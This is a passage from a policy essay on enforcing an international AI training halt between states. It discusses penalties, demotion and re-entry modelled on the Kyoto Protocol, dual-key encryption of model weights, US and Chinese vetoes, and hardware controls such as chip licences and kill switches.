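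A delay would be a simpler penalty than a payment. A state that lost its challenge would postpone its own restart, or the next rise in its ceiling, by as many days as the challenge had delayed the other state. The panel should impose this only if the challenge had no reasonable basis, since a state shouldn't be penalized for questioning a close score in good faith. If the challenge came early enough to cause no delay, there would be no penalty.

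### Demotion and re-entry

A state that breaks the rules after restarting could lose permission to begin new runs, drop to a lower ceiling, or return to the halt's original limit. The response should depend on the cause, type, degree and frequency of the failure, which the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch also had to consider. A state whose monitors broke down for a week might have to pause until it repaired them, while a state that trained a model in secret should face a long demotion.

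Sending a state to the back of the queue is a weak penalty late in the process, because there may be no other states left to wait behind. Delaying the state by a fixed number of months avoids this problem.

The demoted state also needs a clear way back, or it will have little reason to stay in the agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country with a faulty accounting system had three months to submit a plan setting out the causes, the remedies and a timetable of no more than a year. An AI agreement could require a similar plan and let the state resume as soon as inspectors confirmed the repairs. After a deliberate breach, the state would also have to remain demoted for a minimum period. Greece got its decision 17 days after it asked because the reviewers had already visited. The technical body should likewise inspect the repairs before the state applies.

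Demoting a state can stop its next training run but can't undo its last one. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, required a country that exceeded its emissions target to make up the difference plus 30% in the next period, and a tonne of emissions avoided later roughly offsets a tonne emitted earlier.

Cutting a state's future training doesn't undo the advantage it gained by exceeding its ceiling. Suppose B uses 3×10^25 FLOP when its ceiling is 10^25. Under Kyoto's terms, it would give up 1.3 times the excess, or 2.6×10^25 FLOP of future training. This would slow its later work, but B would still have the model and could use it to write code or produce training data for a successor.

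Ordering B to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem, because inspectors couldn't be sure that B had deleted every copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. B's engineers would also remember which methods had worked.

The parties would therefore need to prepare before anyone restarted. They could require each state to keep new models in monitored data centres, encrypted so that decrypting them required one key from the state and another from the technical body. If a panel ruled against the state, the technical body could withhold its key. This would work only if nobody had made an unprotected copy, so it would be most useful against a state that had restarted in good faith and then lost a dispute over its score.

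### Rulings against the United States or China

Under the later MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. A different voting rule would remove the veto, but neither country would have to obey the result. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed the following month to the WTO's appeals body, which couldn't hear cases, so the ruling didn't take effect.

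A ruling can still be useful by establishing what happened. In the comments on the essay about Plan A, its author compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, where each side knows that the other's radar can detect a missile launch. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal, so governments would have to rely on experts, who notoriously disagree. A panel with American and Chinese inspectors could give a clearer signal if it answered a narrow question, such as whether a training run had used 10^25 FLOP or three times as much. It should be able to publish that answer even if the council can't agree on a response.

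Other governments could then respond to the finding by restricting exports of chips or chipmaking machines, or by imposing tariffs. Letting the injured state exceed its own ceiling by the same amount would be a poor remedy, because it would lead to a second dangerous training run.

Hardware controls could make a ruling easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues mention several options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several parties renewed their licences. Important data centres could be located in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement.

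Each of these could enforce a ruling without the loser's cooperation, but a government could also misuse them. The critic of the AI Futures Project warns that a country less dependent on AI chips might provoke the destruction of both sides' chips because it expected to lose less than its rival. Licences would be safer than kill switches, since they could lapse for a few weeks and then resume. The parties could also agree that a licence lapses only after a joint panel confirms a breach, though both governments would then fight hard over who sat on it.
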